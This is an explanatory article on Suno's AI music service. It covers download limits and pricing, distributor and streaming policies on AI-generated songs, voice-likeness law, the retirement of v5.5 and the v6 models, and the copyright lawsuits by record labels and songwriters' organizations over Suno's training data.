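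A song, its stems and any other file formats together count as one download. Downloading the song again doesn't use another download, and failed downloads don't count. The two songs from one generation count separately, so Lena would use two downloads to get both. Unused downloads expire at the end of the billing month.

The limits also apply to songs made before September. If Lena didn't save the ballad while v5.5 was available, downloading it now will use one of her 20 monthly downloads. Mubert's *Suno Download Limits* (2026) calculates that someone on Pro with 400 older songs would need 20 months to download them all. On Premier it would take seven months. The total subscription cost would be similar, at $200 on Pro and $210 on Premier.

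Premier subscribers can download work from Suno Studio, the multitrack editor, without limit, which suits people who finish their songs in other software. A new Platinum plan costs $120 a month and includes 120 downloads. Suno advertises commercial rights for Platinum, but the assignment clause names only Pro and Premier, so Terms.Law advises asking Suno before assuming Platinum subscribers get the same assignment.

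Free accounts opened before 3 September came with up to seven lifetime downloads, for personal use only. Mubert reports that newer free accounts get only occasional trial downloads. By 29 November, Terms.Law listed the free plan's monthly download allowance as zero.

Suno says subscribers can buy extra downloads but gives no price in its announcement or FAQ. The $2.99 figure comes from Roo Knows, whose author reports seeing it on the purchase screen on 3 September, with no discount for packs of five or ten. Mubert, a competitor, still found no price on Suno's help pages in mid-October. The figure is plausible, but users should check the purchase screen before relying on it.

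At that price, someone who releases 27 songs in a month would pay:

Pro: $10 + (7 × $2.99) = $30.93

Premier: $30

Premier is therefore 93 cents cheaper and has four times as many credits. At 26 songs, Pro is cheaper, at $27.94. With yearly billing, Pro works out to $8 a month and Premier to $24, and Premier becomes cheaper at 26 songs ($24 compared with $25.94).

Few musicians release that many songs. Someone who releases one a week needs four or five downloads a month, well within the Pro allowance. The limit is more likely to affect people who make background music in bulk or download dozens of drafts to compare outside Suno. A Pro subscriber can generate 500 songs a month but download only one in 25 without paying extra.

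### Finding a distributor

Musicians usually put their songs on Spotify and other streaming services through a distributor, a company that delivers the recordings and passes on the royalties. Each distributor sets its own rules and can reject a song even if Suno permits its sale.

Believe, a French music company, and its distributor TuneCore changed their policy on Suno twice in 2026. On 30 April, they began blocking songs made partly or fully on AI platforms they considered unlicensed, including Suno. TuneCore said that any generative AI a musician used, at any point, must have been trained on fully licensed data. Writing her own lyrics would not have exempted Lena's song, because the rule concerned the model's training data.

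On 8 September, the day before v6 came out, Believe (2026) announced that songs from Suno's "new industry partner model" would become eligible for TuneCore. The agreement doesn't cover earlier models, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno inks global licensing deal with Believe* (2026). Lena's ballad therefore still doesn't qualify, though she could release a v6 song there.

Suno lets her use the old ballad as the starting point for a v6 cover, but the cover may count as a remix under Suno's terms, and she couldn't sell a remix. To avoid that problem, she could enter the same lyrics and style prompt into v6 as a new song, though the melody will almost certainly be different.

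Believe relies on software to enforce its policy. In Music Business Worldwide's *Believe and TuneCore are blocking distribution of Generative AI tracks*, Believe's chief executive, Denis Ladegaillerie, describes the software as "99% reliable" and able to identify which model made a song. The article doesn't explain what the percentage measures. The policy now also depends on telling v5.5 songs from v6 songs, which may be harder than telling Suno songs from human recordings.

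Other distributors are more open. Dynamoi's *Distributors That Accept AI Music* (2026), a vendor's guide, lists DistroKid, RouteNote, UnitedMasters, LANDR, Amuse and Symphonic as accepting AI music, some with limits on volume or where they will send it. Symphonic requires users to disclose how they used AI. A review of 1,551 AI recordings, cited by Music Business Worldwide, found that DistroKid distributed more than 75% of the most popular ones.

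CD Baby rejects fully AI-generated songs but may accept ones in which AI only assisted. Identity Music's *AI Music* sets out a similar policy. Identity Music also keeps any song with AI-generated elements out of Content ID, YouTube's system for finding copies of registered recordings. It explains that the same model could produce similar output for other creators, who could then face false claims. This is a good reason for Lena not to register her accompaniment with Content ID, even if another distributor would let her.

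Unchained Music (2026) rejects songs from platforms that lack full licensing from major and independent rights holders, and names Suno as one of these platforms. Switching to v6 probably wouldn't get a song accepted, because v6 has no licence from Universal or Sony.

Bandcamp, where musicians sell directly to fans, bans music made "wholly or in substantial part" by AI, according to Ars Technica's *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform* (2026). The ballad would almost certainly break this rule, whichever version of Suno made it.

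For a song made with v5.5, Lena's best option is probably one of the six distributors on Dynamoi's list. She should check the distributor's current policy first, because these rules can change within months, and describe the song accurately when she uploads it. *A New Partnership with Believe and TuneCore* (Shulman, 2026) explains that Suno has introduced watermarking and fingerprinting to help others identify its songs. Suno's terms forbid removing them to hide where a song came from.

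### What streaming services do with the song

Spotify accepts AI music and lets artists disclose in a song's credits how they used AI. Artists supply this information through their distributor, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to show AI tags in Song Credits*. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’* reports that when Spotify announced this approach in September 2025, it said the disclosures were not meant to lower a song's ranking.

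*Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they're humans or AI* (Carman, 2026) reports that Spotify also began asking artists in August 2026 whether they were human or AI. Spotify stopped recommending invented AI artists, which it calls AI Personas, under a policy that took effect in mid-September. Listeners can still search for their music. RouteNote stresses that the label describes the artist's identity and isn't meant for real musicians who use AI tools.

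If Lena releases the ballad under her own name and discloses the generated vocals, she should therefore stay eligible for recommendations. But if she invents a cowboy singer with an AI-generated face and life story, Spotify may treat him as an AI Persona, even though his voice is based on hers.

Deezer is stricter. It uses its own software to detect fully AI-generated songs, labels them and keeps them out of its algorithmic recommendations. Because the software analyzes the sound, it would probably flag the ballad even though Lena wrote the words. In *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (July 2026), Deezer said it would also remove AI songs used for streaming fraud or not played for at least six months. If Lena shared the ballad with only a few friends, Deezer could remove it after six months without a play.

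At the peak in June 2026, Deezer received 90,000 AI-generated songs a day, more than half of all new uploads. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026), published in April, reports that AI music accounts for only 1–3% of streams on the service. It also reports that 85% of AI music streams in 2025 were fraudulent. Deezer doesn't pay for these streams, which typically come from bots used to collect royalties.

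If the same share is fraudulent now, genuine plays of AI music make up about 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams on Deezer. Ladegaillerie estimates that the share across the whole industry is less than 0.5%.

### When the voice is the user's own

Spotify bans voice cloning and impersonation without consent, according to PYMNTS's *Spotify Rolls Out New Filters, Disclosure Rules for AI Content*. Lena has consented to the use of her own voice, so the ballad doesn't break this rule. She should still use the category for AI-generated vocals in Spotify's credits, because the vocals are AI-generated even though they sound like her. She should also describe the lyrics as her own work.

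Other platforms may require an AI label. The distributor LabelGrid warns that proper labelling is "not optional" on TikTok. The EU's AI Act also requires disclosure of deepfakes, which include generated audio that resembles a real person and could falsely pass as authentic. A realistic clone of one's own voice might fit that definition, since the rule makes no explicit exception for people who clone themselves. The rule exempts purely personal, non-professional use and allows artistic works to carry a less intrusive notice.

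A listener might mistake the ballad for a famous country singer's. Some people sound alike, and an accidental resemblance doesn't by itself mean that Lena has broken the law. Her intent and how she presents the song matter much more.

In the best-known US case, *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court allowed Bette Midler to sue over a car commercial in which one of her former backing singers deliberately imitated her. The backing singer used her own voice, so doing that isn't a complete defense for someone who sets out to copy a star. The ruling concerned the deliberate imitation of a widely known, distinctive voice to sell a product, so a singer who just happens to sound like Midler is in a much stronger position.

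State laws differ. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice, whether recorded or simulated, against unauthorized commercial use. Lena's risk would be greater if she put the star's name in the title, used similar artwork or advertised the song as a lost recording.

A streaming service might remove the song after a complaint, before anyone has established whose voice it is. Lena's original unaccompanied recording, her invoice and the date she created the profile would help her dispute the complaint. This evidence is useful only if the song sounds like her, and v5.5 may have made the voice sound more like the star's. Before releasing the song, she should play it and the original recording to someone who knows her singing. If the song sounds more like the star than like her, she should choose another version or record the vocal herself.

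## Why v5.5 was withdrawn and what carried over to v6

Suno withdrew v5.5 to comply with its November 2025 settlement with Warner Music. To end the copyright lawsuit, Suno had agreed to launch licensed models and retire its old ones. It released v5.5 four months after the settlement, and the model was available for 167 days.

### The record companies' lawsuit

In June 2024, Universal, Sony and Warner, the three largest record companies, sued Suno in a federal court in Massachusetts, accusing it of training its models on their recordings without permission. They sued Udio, a rival song generator, separately. Crowell & Moring's *Major American Music Labels Sue Generative AI Music Platforms* (2024), a law firm's note to clients, calls the action the first of its kind over AI audio. The companies wanted a court order to stop the training and $150,000 for each recording, according to Manatt's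 *Major Labels File Suit Against AI Music Start-Ups for Unlicensed Training*. Their complaint named 560 recordings, which comes to $84 million at that rate.

Suno has admitted that its training data includes "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, as MusicRadar's *Suno scraped millions of songs from YouTube, Deezer and stock music libraries* recounts. It argues that training on copyrighted music is fair use, which allows some copying without permission under US law. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original.

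Suno's case depends heavily on the first factor. Copying is more likely to be fair if it is transformative, meaning it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. Shulman called Suno's technology transformative when the labels sued. In a 2024 blog post, he wrote that "learning is not infringing" and compared Suno's training to a kid learning to write rock songs by listening to rock. The comparison leaves out the copying, which the labels object to most. A kid can learn from a song on the radio without copying it, but Suno had to download the recordings to train on them.

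The labels' market dilution theory, which concerns the fourth factor, holds that large numbers of generated songs can damage the market for recordings even if none of the songs copies a particular recording. The labels cite Deezer's figures on AI uploads as evidence. But AI music gets only a small share of Deezer's streams, so the harm looks much smaller if a court counts streams rather than uploads.

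### The Warner settlement and the wait for v6

Warner was the first of the three companies to settle with Suno. Constantin (2026), in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*, reports that the agreement committed Suno to launching more advanced licensed models and retiring its existing ones. v5.5 didn't exist at the time of the agreement, but retiring v5 while keeping a newer model without such licences would have defeated its purpose. Suno didn't normally remove a model as soon as it had a better one, and users could still select older models after v5.5 came out.

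In the v5.5 launch post, Shulman wrote that voice fidelity, personalized sound and custom models would "lay the foundation" for models that Suno planned to launch with the music industry later that year. He didn't mention that Suno would then withdraw v5.5, so only subscribers who had followed the Warner case could have known how long their new model would last.

The idea that v5.5 laid groundwork has some merit. The Warner deal is supposed to let users make songs with the voices of artists who agree to take part. This requires a model that can reproduce a particular voice and a way to control who uses it, and Suno had to develop both for Voices.

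Days before v5.5 came out, Tim Ingham, the founder of Music Business Worldwide, asked in a column where the licensed model was, 114 days after the settlement. Music Business Worldwide reports that a coalition of artists' representatives had launched a campaign called Say No to Suno in February, describing the service as a "brazen smash and grab" platform.

Suno kept earning money from the disputed models while v6 was delayed. In February the company reported annual recurring revenue of $300 million, a rate that would bring in about $137 million over the 167 days of v5.5, though subscribers would have paid some of that anyway. Jack Brody told Axios that Suno built v6 from the ground up, which could explain the wait, since nine or ten months is not obviously unreasonable for that. Nothing public shows that Suno held v6 back on purpose.

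### The leaked training inventory

In July 2026, a hacker who had also taken customer data showed journalists files on how Suno collected its training music. The files include source code from 2023 and 2024 whose comments list several datasets and their lengths. The table uses the figures in 404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius*.

| Dataset | Hours | Share of total |
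| --- | --- | --- |
| ytm_tagged (apparently YouTube Music) | 152,162 | 40% |
| youtube_music | 113,879 | 30% |
| Pond5, a stock music library | 62,117 | 16% |
| IMSLP, a library of mostly classical music | 19,514 | 5% |
| Genius, a lyrics site | 17,615 | 5% |
| Deezer | 12,287 | 3% |
| Jamendo, Freesound and MuseScore | 4,239 | 1% |

The total is 381,813 hours, or almost 44 years of continuous audio, though some recordings may appear in more than one dataset. Another file gives a count of 2,013,545 clips from YouTube Music. If this is the collection in the second row, its clips average 3.4 minutes, about the length of a whole song.

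At that length, the full inventory would contain about 6.8 million recordings. Suno has admitted in court to training on tens of millions, so the list is probably far from complete. According to MusicRadar, the files also suggest that Suno trained its vocal models on a cappella versions of songs from YouTube and tried to download around 1 million hours of podcasts.

Suno didn't dispute the figures in its reply to 404 Media. A spokesperson said the company had already disclosed training on publicly available music files from the open internet, and that its goal was to help people make original music, "not replicate someone else's".

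The code is too old to show what Suno used to train v5.5. The newest model at the end of 2024 was v4, and Suno could have added or removed any of these datasets in the following 15 months. Suno probably didn't discard most of its training music and start again for v5.5, since it described v6 as the model built from the ground up. But no public document lists the recordings used to train v5.5.

### Where the Universal and Sony cases stand

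Universal and Sony didn't settle. Their original lawsuit now also covers how Suno obtained the recordings, and they have filed a second lawsuit over many more recordings.

The new claim is about stream ripping, which means saving a file from a service meant only to play it. Suno told the labels in May 2025 that it had downloaded audio from YouTube with open-source tools such as YT-DLP. The labels say these tools get around YouTube's "rolling cipher", which hides the address of the media file. US law forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Suno argues that anyone can watch YouTube's videos for free, so the cipher at most controls copying, which this part of the law doesn't cover.

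On 18 August 2026, Judge F. Dennis Saylor allowed the claim to proceed. He wrote that the answer will depend on evidence about how the cipher and the tools work, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*. The claim could matter even if Suno wins on fair use, because it concerns how Suno got the recordings as well as what it did with them. The labels are asking for up to $2,500 per act of circumvention.

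The labels had also run audio fingerprinting software on the training data and found their own recordings in it, as Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony seek to add over 61k recordings to Suno lawsuit* reports. Saylor refused to let them add 61,026 recordings to the first case because that would delay a decision on fair use. He suggested a separate lawsuit, and they filed one on 18 September over 60,202 recordings. In the complaint, the labels say they originally named only 560 recordings because Suno wouldn't disclose what it had trained on, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026).

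Damages in the second case would total $9.03 billion at the legal maximum for willful infringement, $150,000 per recording. That is well above Suno's valuation of $5.4 billion. The ordinary minimum of $750 per recording would bring the total to about $45 million. A loss could be anything from a manageable expense to the end of the company, depending on how many claims succeed and how the court sees Suno's conduct.

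Suno answered the second complaint on 20 October. It admitted again that it had taken training audio from YouTube with YT-DLP but denied that this was unlawful. It also accused the labels of misusing copyright to extend a monopoly over music, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026).

Ten days later, Suno asked Saylor to pause the second case until he rules on fair use in the first. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that both sides in the first case now have until 22 June 2027 to file motions that could decide it without a trial. A ruling on fair use is therefore unlikely before the second half of 2027. Retiring v5.5 doesn't end these cases, because they concern copying that has already happened.

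Other American opponents have sued Suno. The country artist Tony Justice has brought a proposed class action that includes a stream-ripping claim, and the music publisher Round Hill sued in August 2026.

### Songwriters' cases in other countries

The labels claim that Suno's training infringed their copyrights, but they don't currently claim that its songs do. In US law, the copyright in a sound recording covers the recorded sounds, so a new recording that merely imitates them doesn't infringe it. Songwriters, however, own melodies and lyrics, which a generated song can reproduce without containing any of the original recording. The organizations that collect their royalties have therefore included Suno's output in their cases.

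The German organization GEMA won most of its case against Suno over six well-known songs, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5", in a Munich regional court on 31 July 2026. Suno denied copying the songs directly but admitted using "Forever Young" during development, the music site laut.de reports in *KI-Urteil* (2026). The court barred Suno from copying the songs or training on them without permission. Suno must also disclose its revenue from the infringement, according to Claims Journal's *German Court Rules AI Music Firm Suno Broke Copyright Rules* (2026). The court has yet to decide damages, and the judgment was not final when issued.

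The reasoning reaches further than six songs. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), from a branch of the British journalists' union, explains that the court found four kinds of infringement:

- copying the songs in the United States for training
- storing them in the model in Germany
- offering that model to the public
- reproducing the songs in its output

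The second finding is the most contentious. AI companies say that a model contains only weights, not copies of songs. The court reasoned that if users can get a song out of the model, the model contains it. It compared the model to an MP3 file, which also discards part of the original sound but still counts as a copy. A British court had reached the opposite conclusion about an image generator in a case brought by the picture agency Getty. The MP3 comparison works well for a song the model can reproduce, but much less well for the millions of recordings that may have left only a faint trace in its weights.

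The Munich court also spent 30 pages on American fair use, because the training took place in the United States. It decided that Suno had no lawful access to the songs and that no exception applied. Saylor doesn't have to follow a German court's reading of US law, and may have much more evidence about how the tools work.

The Danish organization Koda sued Suno in Copenhagen in November 2025. It wants a declaration that Suno illegally trained on its members' music and made that music available through its service, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno sued again*. The case has since moved to Denmark's Eastern High Court. PRS for Music, which represents British songwriters, announced on 3 December 2026 that it had joined.

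PRS brought new evidence about songs by Coldplay, Oasis, Wham! and a-ha. *PRS for Music joins Koda's Suno lawsuit in Denmark* (Boles, 2026) reports that, according to PRS and Koda, a musicologist found one Suno track to be beyond doubt a cover of a-ha's "Take On Me". This evidence comes from one side, and its weight will depend partly on how the track was made. A close copy is more troubling if it came from a vague description than if someone entered the original lyrics and kept trying until the melody appeared.

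SOCAN sued Suno in Canada over at least 150 songs, as B.T.'s *Endnu en musikorganisation sagsøger AI-selskab for at stjæle sange* (2026) reported in September.

### What is known about v6's training data

Suno replaced v5.5 with v6 and v6-wild, both for subscribers, and v6-mini, which is faster and open to everyone. It developed them with Warner, BMG and Believe. All three models can start from text, audio, images or video. In Simple mode, a user can describe a change in ordinary language, and the model selects a cover, an extension or another way to make it.

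Axios has the most specific public account of the training data. Brody said Suno trained v6 on licensed Warner music and Suno user data, and also used "technical and preference learnings" from earlier models. At launch, Suno was still adding music from BMG and from participating Believe and TuneCore artists, so headlines that describe v6 as trained on Warner and BMG catalogs overstate BMG's contribution at that point.

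Constantin notes that Suno's announcement doesn't identify the catalogs or the amount of music. It is also unclear what counts as user data. Uploaded demos, choices between two songs and songs made with v5.5 would all fit, but they raise different questions.

The most awkward possibility is that v6 was trained on songs made with earlier models. v5.5 learned how music sounds partly from its training recordings, so a new model trained on its songs could pick up some of the same patterns without being trained on the original recordings. Training one model on another's output is called distillation.

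Universal and Sony make the related accusation that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). No court has decided whether Suno did this or whether it would infringe the labels' rights. Until Suno explains what its user data included, "developed with licensed partners" is a safer description of v6 than "free of unlicensed music".

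The partners receive a share of Suno's revenue, but Brody wouldn't disclose the terms. He described "phase two" as products built around individual artists, who can choose to take part and get paid. Ali Gatie is already trying something similar by letting fans change the lyrics and production of his songs on Suno.

### What v5.5 users kept

Suno documents what happened to finished songs and Custom Models more clearly than what happened to voice profiles and My Taste. The table is based on Suno's v6 FAQ and its release notes up to 23 November.

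| What the user had | What happened | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finished songs | They stayed in the library unchanged | Stated by Suno |
| Unfinished songs | Users can continue them, but only with v6 models | Stated by Suno |
| Custom Models | Suno moved them to v6 automatically | Stated by Suno |
| Voice profiles | Voices still exists, and old profiles probably still work | Indirect |
| My Taste | Probably continued | Indirect |
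| Planned voice sharing | Not among the released features | Release notes |

A Custom Model stayed in the menu, but the underlying model changed. Weights added to v5.5 would not work in v6, which was built from scratch, so Suno probably retrained the Custom Model on the uploaded tracks.

An upgraded model may therefore have learned different things from the same songs. For example, it might copy the guitar sound better than before but the drums worse. Someone who relied on a v5.5 Custom Model should try a few familiar prompts before using the new version for a project. If the results disappoint, they can build another model from a better selection of tracks.

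In autumn 2026, Suno also doubled the number of inputs for Custom Models and let Premier subscribers share them, which v5.5 never allowed. Bandmates therefore no longer need to train separate copies.

The evidence on Voices is weaker. Suno's v6 FAQ doesn't mention the feature, but the website still listed Voices and Custom Models as products beneath an October announcement, *Introducing Speech (beta)* (Brody, 2026). The September terms of service also cover saved voices. Neither proves that every old profile survived or sounds the same in v6. Lena, the singer from the earlier examples, can check by opening the Voices menu and making one pair of songs. If "Lena, quiet" has disappeared or sounds wrong, the obvious remedy is to make a new profile from her original recording.

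Suno's old advice to select v5.5 when a voice sounds wrong is obsolete, but the other remedies still make sense.

My Taste was the easiest feature to carry over because it never depended on v5.5. Suno's release notes don't mention removing it, and users can check for it in the menu under their profile picture.

Voice sharing is the only promise from the v5.5 launch that Suno hasn't visibly kept. In March, Shulman said it would come but gave no date. By late November, subscribers could share workspaces and Premier users could share Custom Models, but the release notes didn't list voice sharing. Sharing a voice is riskier than sharing a sound. A singer who lets a bandmate use a profile would need to know which songs the bandmate may make and how to withdraw permission later.

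### New controls, and reactions to the change

The Variety slider in v6 rewrites the style prompt. This can help someone whose songs have begun to sound alike, but it can also undo careful editing. If Lena uses the Magic Wand, deletes "pedal steel" and leaves Variety turned up, Suno may change her prompt again before it makes the song. Suno says setting the slider to 0 gives users full control of their style tags. A blind test also needs the slider at 0, so that the prompts stay the same on both sides.

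Max Mode spends more credits on a v6 generation to try to get a better result. Suno recommends it for songs longer than two minutes, covers that should stay close to the original, transferring one song's style to another, and keeping vocals consistent throughout a track. It is therefore worth trying when a voice profile drifts between verses.

Suno doesn't explain how Max Mode works or give its price in the FAQ. Max Mode could make several candidates and keep the best, or do more computation on one. An ordinary generation costs the same as with v5.5, though adding many images and videos to a prompt can raise the price.

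There is little good evidence of how users felt about losing v5.5. Suno evidently expected some of them to miss the older models, since its FAQ addresses this and points to a tutorial on getting similar results. The Japanese reviewer described by Roo Knows had trouble telling v5.5 and v6 apart, which suggests that some people lost very little. But one reviewer's experience may not be typical of users who had spent months learning which prompts worked in v5.5.

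Those users may have lost something even if v6 is better on average. A musician halfway through an album wants the next song to match the last one, and a better model doesn't guarantee that. Lyricists could have a more specific complaint if v6 sings words less clearly, as the *YuE2* test suggests.

Users can't go back to v5.5, because it ran only on Suno's servers. Someone who needs the same model in five years would be safer with an open-weight generator such as ACE-Step 1.5, since they can keep a copy on their own computer.
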